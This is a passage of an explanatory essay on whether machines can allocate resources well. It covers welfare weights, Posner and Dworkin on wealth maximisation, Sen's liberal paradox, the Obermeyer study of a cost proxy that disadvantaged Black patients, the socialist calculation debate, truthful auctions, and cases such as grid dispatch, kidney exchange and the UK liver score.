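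A company has no welfare of its own, so the smelter's $12,000 has to be counted as money going to its owners, workers and customers. Suppose a quarter of it goes to workers who live in the poor district. The smelter's share is then worth $9{,}000 + 3{,}000w$, and serving homes first gives the higher total only if $w$ is above 3. Anyone the designers leave out, such as people downwind of the power station, has a weight of zero.

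### Posner and Dworkin on wealth

Richard Posner, an American legal scholar who later became a federal judge, thought the plain dollar total was a good standard. In the 1970s he argued that courts should choose the rules that maximise society's wealth. By wealth he meant everything people value, measured by what they would pay for it or, if they already own it, by what they would accept to give it up.

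Posner thought this improved on adding up happiness. Judges can estimate what things are worth to people in money, but they can't measure pleasure. A thief's enjoyment also counts towards total happiness, whereas in a market people usually have to produce something others want before they can buy anything. Posner also appealed to consent. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has no complaint, and drivers might similarly accept a rule that sometimes leaves accident victims uncompensated if it makes everyone's insurance cheaper.

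In *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied with an example. A poor, sick man owns a book he loves, but he would sell it for $2 to buy medicine. A rich man would pay $3 for it, although he will probably never read it. A tyrant takes the book from the poor man and gives it to the rich one, without compensation. By Posner's measure, society is now $1 wealthier. Dworkin thinks it isn't better in any respect, because wealth matters only when it leads to something else that matters, so there is no gain to weigh against the injustice.

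Posner replied to Dworkin and another critic, the legal scholar Anthony Kronman, in *The Value of Wealth* (1980). His theory has a partial defence against the tyrant, because it favours voluntary exchange wherever people can bargain at low cost, as two men with one book normally can. Dworkin had ruled out this defence by supposing that the tyrant's method cost less than haggling. Posner also accepted some harsh results. In *The Economics of Justice* (1981) he wrote that under his theory a person born unable to produce enough to live on would have no right to support. By 1990 he thought that the best argument for maximising wealth was practical rather than moral.

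Posner's practical argument is serious, since societies that protect property and trade have generally become richer and freer. But it supports a system in which people trade. A machine that estimates what everyone would pay and then moves electricity by command does what the tyrant did with the book, with better estimates. Posner could point to the poor district's consent if it had owned its 60 MWh and sold them to the smelter, but not if the machine reassigned them.

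### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Many economists would accept most of these criticisms and still use efficiency as a partial test. They think a grid should make total value as large as possible, and the government should help the poor separately, through taxes and benefits. Suppose the machine gives the smelter its 60 MWh, and the state then takes $8,000 from the smelter and gives it to the poor district. Compared with serving homes first, the smelter is $4,000 better off and the district is $2,000 better off, a combined gain of $6,000.

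In 1994, the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave another reason to redistribute through taxes. If courts and agencies favour people with low incomes, they reduce the incentive to earn more, just as an income tax does, but their decisions also serve their other purposes less efficiently. Taxes cause only the first problem, so they are the more efficient way to redistribute. Redistributing only through taxes also has the advantage that voters can see all of it in one place.

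This is a good reason not to try to solve inequality in every public decision, but it depends on somebody making the payment. The machine that runs the grid doesn't set taxes, and the Kaldor-Hicks test is satisfied even if nobody pays. Its defenders sometimes reply that over many decisions everyone will win some and lose some. But the poor district would lose every cold night, because the same reason applies each time.

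Collecting taxes also costs money, and taxes may discourage work or investment. If half the money is lost in these ways, the state must take $12,000 from the smelter to give the district $6,000, which uses up the smelter's whole gain. If more than half is lost, it would be cheaper to give the district electricity.

Another difficulty is that a cheque next month comes too late to heat a flat tonight or help somebody who has died of cold. If the money came beforehand, the district might bid $250 per MWh instead of $100. Its 60 MWh would then be worth $15,000, more than the $12,000 the smelter would pay, and serving homes first would become the efficient plan. Which plan is efficient depends partly on who had money to begin with, so a government can't always settle efficiency first and fairness afterwards.

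The economists' reply, that fairness can be left to the benefits system, is of little use for decisions such as who gets rent aid in Allegheny County, because rent aid is part of how that system redistributes. Similarly, a machine ruler that controlled taxes as well as the grid could make the compensating payments itself, but it would need welfare weights to set their size.

### Sen's liberal paradox

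Every version of efficiency except the purely technical one usually starts from what people want. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that personal liberty can conflict even with the Pareto test, which looks like the safest version because it is hard to see who could object to a change that everybody prefers.

Sen's proof assumes only a little liberty, which is that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of outcomes that is their own business, such as whether they sleep on their back or on their belly. He showed that no rule can guarantee this, follow everyone's wishes when they are unanimous, and avoid circular rankings (A above B, B above C, and C above A) whatever people's preferences are.

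His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's once-banned novel.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book himself than let Lewd enjoy it, and Lewd likes the thought of Prude having to read it. The conflict appears in three steps:

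1. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude should decide. He chooses nobody.
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide. He chooses to read it.
3. Both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto test that outcome is better.

As Econlib points out, society's preferences now form a cycle. Leaving the book unread ranks above Prude reading it, which ranks above Lewd reading it, which ranks above leaving it unread. The cycles behind Arrow's theorem can come from majorities overruling minorities, but this one arises without anyone being outvoted. If each man makes his own choice, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would have preferred that Prude read it instead of Lewd. A machine that enforced Pareto efficiency would reject that result and might make Prude read a book he wants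 to throw away.

Erasmo's *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* follows the argument over Sen's result from the first replies in 1971 to an exchange in 1996 that included the economist James Buchanan. One suggestion is to let the two men make a contract in which Prude promises to read the book if Lewd promises not to. They would be choosing freely, but somebody would have to watch Prude to make sure he kept reading. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested treating rights as limits on what society may choose between. Each man decides what he himself reads, and society ranks only the options that remain.

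Nozick's solution suits an optimiser well because its designers can add rights to its other limits, but somebody still has to list those rights. Suppose a resident of the rich district would pay $50 to have the poor district's Christmas lights switched off, even though she doesn't want the electricity. A machine that maximises willingness to pay will count her $50 unless its designers have told it to ignore preferences about other people's lights. Sen thought that liberty might depend less on the rule for combining preferences than on people learning to respect each other's private choices.

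### When cost stood in for medical need

Even after people agree on a standard, a machine can work only with what somebody has recorded. No database directly records welfare or medical need, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for them. Tasioulas thinks wealth is often the proxy for preference satisfaction. Governments then pay too much attention to gross domestic product and neglect things that markets supply badly, such as access to justice and a sustainable environment.

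The best-known study of a proxy going wrong is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Many American hospitals run programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. The industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million people a year.

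The software in the study used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the cost of their care in the next. At the hospital that supplied the data, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But at the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

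The difference arose because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Their care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest causes including poverty, distance from clinics, discrimination and distrust of doctors. The software treated low spending as a sign of good health, so patients who had struggled to get care were less likely to get extra care.

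To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They replaced the healthiest white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. This table describes the patients each model put in its top 3%.

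| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, and a hospital could have defended using any of them. Predicting total cost makes some sense, because the programme is partly meant to save money. But the model that predicted illness put nearly twice as many Black patients in the top group as the model that predicted cost. The choice of what to predict, one line in the design, affected these patients more than any likely improvement in accuracy would have.

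Having doctors in the process hardly helped. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. Although the doctors could see more than the score, it largely determined which patients they considered.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same algorithm but had it predict a mixture of health and cost, which cut that excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

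New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the software, on 25 October 2019, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* names the product as Impact Pro and reports that the regulators told the company either to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. In Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, UnitedHealth welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well, which was the problem. The company added that hospitals should also rely on a doctor's knowledge of the patient, but doctors' knowledge had corrected little of the bias at the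 hospital in the study.

Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, told Fierce Healthcare that the software was a rules-based system, not AI. If she is right, the case is still a warning about AI, because a more powerful system would have predicted cost more accurately without predicting need any better. She also thought hospitals would be wrong to give up such tools, and the results with the new target support that view.

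The new target is a proxy too. A count of chronic conditions gives a mild thyroid problem the same weight as heart failure, and the sickest patients aren't always the ones whom extra nursing helps most. Designers can't avoid proxies, but they can say which one they have chosen. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* tells evaluators to check whether the quantity a model predicts is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. Caputo notes that American federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", and wants a dossier on each system used in an administrative action, recording its purpose and how the agency tested it. The dossier for the hospital software might have given its purpose as "to find the patients with the greatest medical needs", while an honest description of its output would have been "next year's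 bill". Anyone who read both could have asked why they differed.

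## Whether a machine can have the knowledge that allocation needs

The hospital software worked from detailed insurance records, but they didn't show how ill each patient was, which was the fact it needed. A machine that allocated a whole country's resources would need far more facts, which people may never have written down or may have good reasons to lie about. Economists have argued for a century about whether any central authority could overcome this problem. Their dispute, the socialist calculation debate, began with whether a state that owned all the factories could run them sensibly, but the arguments apply to any central planner, including a machine.

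### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate in 1920. Econlib's *Socialist Fantasies* quotes his complaint that utopian writers promise roast pigeons that fly into people's mouths but "omit to show how this miracle is to take place". *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) explains that Mises was willing to assume that the planners meant well and already had a list of the goods people wanted. He thought they would still fail, because they couldn't tell which way of producing those goods wasted the least.

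Suppose planners can build a bridge with 100 tonnes of steel and 200 of timber, or with 60 tonnes of steel and 400 of timber. If steel costs $800 a tonne and timber $300, the first bridge costs $140,000 and the second $168,000. If timber costs only $100, the first costs $100,000 and the second $88,000. Builders can choose sensibly without knowing who else wants steel or timber, because the prices reflect it. Mises argued that prices for capital goods, the materials and machines used to make other things, come from owners trading with one another. A state that owned all the steel and timber would have no such prices. Counting hours of labour instead wouldn't help, because two bridges can take the same labour while one uses up a much scarcer material.

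The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 that planners could find the prices by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for steel, and the managers of state factories would treat it as a real price when choosing production methods. If they ordered 120,000 tonnes at $800 a tonne and the mills could supply only 100,000, the board would raise the price until orders matched supply. Consumer goods and jobs would still have ordinary markets. In an essay published in 1967, Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and wrote that his task had become much simpler, because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

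The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had meanwhile shown how to calculate prices without a market. His method, linear programming, finds the best plan within a set of limits and also produces a shadow price for each scarce resource. So Mises was wrong if he meant that prices can come only from trade. But anyone using the method needs to know what every factory can do and what resources it has.

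Friedrich Hayek had already attacked that assumption in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that nobody ever has all the data, because it exists only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in the minds of separate people. For example, a shipper knows of a steamer about to sail half empty, and a manager knows that a machine stands idle on Thursdays. Much of this knowledge goes out of date within days, and statistics leave it out because statisticians lump together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek therefore wanted the "man on the spot" to decide.

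That person also needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek thought prices supplied this knowledge efficiently. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else. Few of them need to know why the price rose. Hayek later added that competition creates some of the knowledge, since nobody knows the cheapest way to make a thing until rival firms have tried several.

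The debate mixes three problems. The first is computation, or how long it takes to work out a plan when the planner has all the data. The second is information, or whether the planner can get the data. The third is incentives, because people who know how the planner will use their reports may not report honestly. Faster computers greatly ease the computation, but they help with information only if somebody has a way to collect the data, and they do little about incentives.

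### How long a plan takes to compute

The statistician Cosma Shalizi examined the first problem in an essay about Soviet planning. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, takes the fastest known general methods for linear programming and looks at how much work they can require. With $n$ for the number of quantities the planner has to choose, $m$ for the number of limits and $\epsilon$ for the error the planner will accept, the number of steps is at worst proportional to

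$$(m+n)^{3/2}\, n^2 \log(1/\epsilon).$$

If the number of limits grows in proportion to the number of quantities, the computing time grows roughly as $n^{3.5}$. The calculation then takes about 11 times as long for an economy twice the size, and about 30 billion times as long for one 1,000 times the size. Accepting a rougher answer saves very little time, because the computing time depends only on the logarithm of the allowed error.

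The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a problem with that many quantities in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the planner must treat the same product in different places as different goods. With 1,000 locations there are 12 billion quantities, and one plan takes about 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years.

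Shalizi estimated that computers would need about half a century of steady doubling in speed to cancel out that factor of 30 billion. If they had kept to that pace since 2012, the computation he expected to take a thousand years would now take about one, which is still too slow for an economy that changes every day. Lange's idea of setting only the prices doesn't shorten the work, since as far as anyone knows, computing the best prices is as hard as computing the best plan.

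The formula gives a guarantee for the worst case, though, and real economies may be much easier. Cockshott and Cottrell, who advocate computer planning, discuss in *Against Hayek* (2007) whether anyone could solve millions of planning equations. They have long replied that real input-output tables, which record how much of each product goes into making every other, consist mostly of zeros. A bakery uses flour, yeast and electricity but no ball bearings or aircraft tyres. A full table for a million products has a trillion cells. If each product uses 100 others directly, only 100 million cells, or one in 10,000, are nonzero, and software can skip the rest.

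This can greatly reduce the work at each step, though it doesn't divide the economy into separate problems, because steelworks need coal and coal mines need steel. Dapprich and Greenwood report that Cockshott tested his own planning algorithm and found that the work grew only about as fast as $n \log n$. From this he projected that a supercomputer could plan five years of production for 200 million products in 22 minutes.

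How quickly computing time grows with the size of the problem matters much more than the starting time. Suppose each method below could handle 200 million products in 22 minutes, and the planner then had to treat each product separately at 1,000 locations.

| How the work grows | Where the estimate comes from | Time for 200 billion quantities |
|---|---|---|
| $n \log n$ | Cockshott's tests of his own algorithm | About 3 weeks |
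| $n^3$ | Cockshott's and Dapprich's tests of a standard method | About 42,000 years |
| $n^{3.5}$ | Shalizi's worst case | About 1.3 million years |

Cockshott's figure is a projection from test economies with few quantities, so nobody knows whether the first row would hold for a real economy. Fixed costs make the problem harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly the same with three passengers as with 150, so the planner has to decide whether to fly at all and can't treat the cost as proportional to the number of passengers. Shalizi points out that no general method solves large problems of this kind quickly.

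However, the efficiency argument needs only a better plan than people make now, not a perfect one. Computation is also hardly an obstacle for most public decisions, which are far smaller than a national plan. Kube and colleagues' optimiser had about 10,000 households to place, and Allegheny County chooses about 100 tenants a month.

A planner could also split the economy among many computers, each planning its own part mostly independently of the others. Shalizi notes that each computer would then resemble a firm, and the mistakes caused by planning separately would resemble the disorder of a market. If the computers traded to correct those mistakes, the result would be a market economy.

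### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Supporters of planning have often expected better data to give planners the knowledge they need. P2P Foundation's *Computer Advances Cannot Replace the Market-Based Discovery Process* quotes Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, as predicting that the planned economy will grow because data may let people find the market's "invisible hand". But data can take a lot of work to prepare. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post about Soviet planners, mentions a researcher who spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% modelling.

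Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most developed recent argument that AI changes the problem, in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They think AI makes local knowledge easier to move to the centre in three ways. It turns paper archives and handwritten records into searchable data. It studies recordings of people at work to learn skills they can't easily explain. It also finds patterns that no person would notice, such as signs of fraud across millions of payments. Hayek's shopkeeper might have been the only person who knew which customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now see such habits in sales data at its headquarters.

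The second way already happens in call centres. *Labor as Capital*, a working paper on AI and workers' skills, describes AI firms asking a client for recordings of its best staff, so that a model can copy how they solve problems and talk to customers. The client can then give those skills to weaker staff at every branch.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig build a model of a headquarters and its local managers, who might run the cafés in a chain. A manager who owns her café still has a business if she falls out with headquarters, so she has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. While that knowledge stays in her head, the model favours letting her own the café. If AI can pass the knowledge to headquarters, the gain from coordinating all the cafés may outweigh the loss of her extra effort. With similar managers, central ownership is certain to produce more if

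$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

$N$ is the number of cafés, and $K$ is the number that headquarters can keep track of. An extra bit of effort is worth $\lambda$ times as much when headquarters coordinates the cafés as when it doesn't. Without headquarters, a manager could get a fraction $\alpha$ of the effort's uncoordinated value.

In a chain of 100 cafés whose managers could get a fifth of that value on their own, $\alpha$ is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only 50 cafés, $\lambda$ has to be above about 2.4 to meet the condition. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, $\lambda$ only has to be above about 1.2. A chain where coordination makes effort worth 1.5 times as much therefore meets the condition only with AI. Failing to meet it doesn't prove that local ownership is better, because the condition is stricter than necessary.

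The model shows what follows if AI can extract local knowledge, but people who agree with Hayek doubt that it can. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons for doubt themselves. People still read faces and handle objects better than machines in many situations, and machine learning does worst on rare cases because they leave little data to learn from. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent times. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to shrink, but they are writing about an AI that could do all the cognitive work people do, so they have assumed much of what is in dispute.

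AI could also move knowledge in the other direction. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that much of a franchise's unwritten knowledge, in areas such as marketing and supply chains, is at headquarters, while local staff follow a manual. With AI, the owner of a single restaurant could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does. He is also wary of drawing conclusions about Hayek and command economies from a model of firms. That caution seems right, since it is usually easier for a manager to leave a firm than for a citizen to escape a central planner.

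Collecting people's skills may also reduce the supply of new ones. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which young workers learn unwritten skills by doing junior jobs, and firms automate more of those jobs than is good for society. A government that replaced its junior housing officers with software trained on the senior officers' work might do well for a decade and then find that nobody had learned to handle a kind of case missing from its training data.

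### Knowledge that does not exist yet

The economists who follow Hayek most closely don't think better recording solves the problem. In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) argue that computation cannot replace the process of discovery that happens when firms compete. They wrote before Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter appeared, but their argument applies to it. Boettke and Candela describe the computer proposals as "putting an old wine into an irrelevant new bottle", in a passage that Dapprich and Greenwood quote. Kane, a technology policy researcher, reaches the same conclusion about planning over the internet.

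For example, a woman opens her café at five in the morning because she guesses that nurses coming off the night shift would like breakfast. No database records the demand for a breakfast that nobody sells, and the nurses themselves might not know whether they would buy one. If she is wrong, she loses her own money and goes back to opening at eight, but if she is right, the café across the road copies her. A machine that had read all the city's records couldn't have known the result the day before she first opened early.

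Dapprich and Greenwood think Boettke and Candela underrate what computers could do. Planners can give an optimiser many possible production methods, including inefficient ones, and it will find the combination that costs least. It also produces shadow prices, which local managers could use to judge whether a new method is worth trying. So planners don't need to know the best method beforehand, although somebody has to think of each method and describe it before the optimiser can choose it.

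They also describe a way to find out what consumers want:

1. People spend tokens on goods in state shops.
2. If apples sell out, their price in tokens rises. If apples pile up, it falls.
3. If the price settles above what apples cost to produce, the planners order more of them. If it settles below, they order fewer.

This captures changing tastes among goods that already exist. But it assumes that people will soon want roughly what they wanted recently, and it couldn't register the nurses' wish for breakfast until somebody offered them one. Dapprich's planning model also sets totals only for whole sectors and doesn't specify what each factory should do. Dapprich and Greenwood admit this, and say that planning in enough detail to satisfy Hayek might be too hard to compute.

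A machine could run experiments. It could have 50 randomly chosen cafés open at five in the morning and compare their takings with those of 50 others. Boettke and Candela's argument is therefore much stronger against a machine that calculates from old data than against one that runs experiments. The experimenting machine would need permission to waste some resources, and somebody would have to bear the losses.

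Mises's argument gives no particular reason to prefer officials to machines for public services, because a county has no market price for an avoided eviction whoever makes the decision. Hayek's argument does matter, because a social worker may know that one tenant's sister will take her in, or that another's landlord would accept half the rent. The Allegheny model has a lot of data but may contain neither fact. A language model could interview every tenant and record much of this. Some people might tell it more than they would tell an official, while others would tell it nothing, and the county would have to find out which happened more often.

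### What large companies show

Large companies already plan on a scale that would have impressed Lange. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 a system was automatically generating each store's orders. Managers at headquarters decided what each store would stock. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its shops when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to give out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said a shop manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

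Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also find that big firms have grown. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Firms that invest more in information technology tend to become larger. These findings fit their theory, but large chains can also grow because they get lower prices from suppliers, and a firm's size doesn't show how many decisions it leaves to its branches.

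Shalizi borrows an image from the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars looking at the earth through a telescope that showed firms as green areas and market trades as red lines. The visitor would see mostly green, in capitalist America as well as in the Soviet Union. Much of a capitalist economy therefore runs on planning within firms, which contradicts the claim that planning never works.

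But Walmart's planners have help that a national planner would lack. They buy lorries, land and labour at prices set by other people's trades. They have one clear measure of success, profit. Customers who dislike the plan can shop elsewhere, and if Walmart plans badly for long enough, it shrinks while a rival grows. A machine that ran the whole economy would have to produce its own prices and choose its own measure of success, and it would have no rival to show that it was failing. Companies show that one organisation can process an enormous amount of local data. That is evidence for letting a machine manage a ministry's warehouses, but much weaker evidence that it could replace the markets that supply them.

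### Getting people to report honestly

Suppose a ministry has ten emergency generators and gives them to the hospitals that report the greatest need. A hospital that reports honestly will probably lose to one that exaggerates, so soon they all exaggerate and the reports become useless. Shalizi says that people lie to planners about their resources and abilities, and that mathematics has no good way of dealing with this. Planners can also ask for the wrong thing. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), on a book about Soviet planning, notes that a manager judged by the number of products will prefer ten million defective ones to 9,999,999 excellent ones.

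Economists have a partial answer in mechanism design, the study of rules that lead people with private information to behave as the designer wants. A rule is truthful if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. The standard example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

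Suppose a generator is worth $900 to a bakery, $700 to a garage and $400 to a dairy. If they all bid honestly, the bakery wins, pays the second-highest bid of $700 and comes out $200 ahead. If the bakery bid $1,200 instead, it would still pay $700, and if it bid $600, it would lose the auction. The garage could win only by bidding more than $900, and would then pay $900 for something worth $700 to it.

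Bidders do best to bid exactly what the generator is worth to them, because a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not what the winner pays. If the generator is worth $v$ to a bidder and the highest rival bid is $p$, winning brings a gain of $v - p$. The bidder wants to win when $v$ is above $p$ and lose when it is below, and a bid of $v$ always achieves this. If winners paid their own bids instead, the bakery would try to guess the garage's bid and go slightly above it. If it guessed too low, at $650, the generator would go to the garage, which values it less.

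The same idea works for dividing things up, if each participant pays the value that the others lose because it takes part. On the cold night when an electricity grid had 100 MWh to share, the highest-value plan gave 40 to the rich district and 60 to the smelter. Without the rich district, the smelter would have used 80 and the poor district 20, worth $18,000 to them in total. With the rich district taking part, they got only $12,000 of value, so the rich district paid $6,000. By the same calculation, the smelter paid $6,000. Neither could have gained by lying about what the electricity was worth to it.

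The poor district is still cold, however, because even honest bids depend on income. The designer can apply a welfare weight to the district's bids and adjust the payments so that bidders still do best by bidding honestly, but then somebody has to check who is poor.

Many public services can't charge, and without payments it is much harder to get people to report their preferences truthfully. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a result closely related to Arrow's theorem. If a rule uses people's rankings to choose one of at least three options, and any option could win, then somebody can gain in some situations by misreporting, unless one person always gets their way. Some rules for narrower problems do avoid this. If ten tenants choose from ten flats in a random order, none of them can gain by lying, but the order ignores who needs a ground-floor flat.

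Even a good auction has weaknesses. If the bakery pays the garage to stay away, it gets the generator for $400. A dishonest auctioneer could invent a bid of $899 and make the bakery pay almost its full value, so the bidders need some way to check the machine that runs the auction. The rule also assumes that bidders know what the item is worth to them, but they are often still trying to find that out.

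Setting new targets each year causes a further problem. Suppose a state factory can make 120 tractors a year and its target is 100. If the manager makes 120, next year's target will be 120, and a breakdown that year could cost him his bonus. So he makes 102. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A machine that learned from every report could make it worse, because people would have more reason to hide what they could do. The planner could promise to leave the target alone for five years, but it would then have to ignore what it learned in the meantime.

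AI can catch some lies by comparing a claim with other records, although applicants can also use AI to write more convincing claims. The Allegheny model avoids part of this problem by using records instead of asking tenants how desperate they are. But it considers only tenants with a recent eviction case, so a landlord who is owed rent and learns this may file a case sooner, hoping the county will pay. A more accurate model would not remove that incentive.

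## What happened when machines allocated resources

If central planners fail because they lack facts and receive dishonest reports, machines should do best where meters supply the data, everyone agrees on the goal and mistakes show up within minutes, and worse where people dispute the goal or must wait years to learn whether a decision was right. There is some evidence to test this, because machines have now allocated electricity, organs, emergency cash and shop budgets. The strength of each result depends on what the testers compared the machine with and whether they had built it themselves.

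### Power stations and cooling systems

In much of the United States, a regional grid operator's software sets a target output for each power station about every five minutes. It searches for the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any power line. The day before, another program selects which stations to switch on, which is harder because a large plant can take hours to start. Control room staff can override both programs.

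Before the regional operators took over, utilities mostly ran their own plants and arranged trades with their neighbours. The economist Steve Cicala measured the effect of the change in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (2022), using the fact that areas switched in different years between 1999 and 2012. He found that the new system cut generation costs by about $3 billion a year through better use of existing power stations.

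This is strong independent evidence that central dispatch can beat many separate organisations. But the software works from prices that the power stations' owners submit, and the old utilities used computers too. Cicala therefore measured the combined effect of a market and an optimiser, so the $3 billion saving can't be credited entirely to Hayek's case for markets or to Lange's case for planning by computer.

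The goal is also less clear when there isn't enough electricity. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, the grid operator cut power to millions of people, and the pricing software set prices as low as about $1,200 per MWh, partly because customers without power no longer counted as demand. State regulators ordered the price raised to the legal maximum of $9,000. The market's independent monitor later said it was a mistake to keep the price there for more than a day after the blackouts ended, and estimated the overcharge at $16 billion.

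Cooling a data centre is simpler, because nobody loses anything if the machines stay cool on less electricity. In 2016 Google's AI company DeepMind announced that its models had cut the energy used for cooling by 40% by recommending settings to staff. In 2018 Google let the system operate the controls itself. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy within safety limits. Operators could take back control at any time. Google reported savings of about 12% at first and about 30% after some months of learning.

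Later trials found smaller gains. Luo and colleagues, in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites. Zhan and colleagues tested a different method for 2,000 hours in a working data centre and reported savings of 14% to 21% in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In all these cases the developers measured their own systems, although electricity readings are harder to skew than most measures. They usually compared their systems with ordinary automatic controls, not with manual control by a person.

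### Matching kidney donors

Someone with kidney failure may have a relative who is willing to donate but has the wrong blood or tissue type. Kidney exchange programmes match patient-donor pairs like this so that the patients can swap donors. Hardly anyone disputes the goal, because a swap helps every patient involved.

Software helps because an obvious swap can block better ones. Suppose pair A could swap with B, B with C, and C with D. A coordinator who notices B and C first would arrange their swap, leaving A and D with nobody to swap with. A program that considers all four pairs together would match A with B and C with D, so four patients would get kidneys instead of two. Real programmes also use three-way swaps and long chains, which no coordinator could compare by hand. In 2007 Abraham, Blum and Sandholm published a method that could find the best plan for 10,000 pairs, and the American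 national programme later used software from Sandholm's group.

However, Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm reported in *Failure-Aware Kidney Exchange* (2013) that only about 7% of the national programme's matches led to a transplant. A match could fail because a late blood test showed that the donor was unsuitable, or because a patient became too ill. They proposed weighting each planned transplant by its chance of happening. A plan for ten transplants with a 10% chance each produces one on average, while a plan for four with a 50% chance each produces two, so software that counts only planned transplants would choose the wrong plan.

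Hospitals limit the software even more, because it can match only the pairs they submit. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) found that American hospitals arranged most exchanges themselves instead of sending their pairs to a national platform, where the larger pool would have produced more matches. The researchers estimated that fixing this could raise the number of exchange transplants by 30% to 63%.

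### The British liver score

A donated liver usually goes to one patient, so each offer leaves other people waiting. Until 2018, Britain offered livers to transplant centres by region, and the centres chose among their own patients by estimated need. Since then the National Liver Offering Scheme has ranked most adult patients across the country by a Transplant Benefit Score. The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains that the score combines facts about the donor with facts about the patient. In outline,

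$$\text{score} = \text{expected days alive with this liver} - \text{expected days alive without it},$$

counting only the next five years. The score decides who gets the offer, but the patient's doctors can refuse it. One patient received 34 offers in seven and a half years, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025).

Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, while survival after transplants did not get worse. Some of them had designed the scheme.

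The gain is less clear over a longer period. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme. Since then, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%. These figures don't adjust for how many livers were available or how ill the patients were, so they can't show how much of the change came from the score.

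The main complaint about the score concerns age. In the records of 1,808 patients from Scotland's transplant unit, younger and older people had equally severe liver disease but very different scores.
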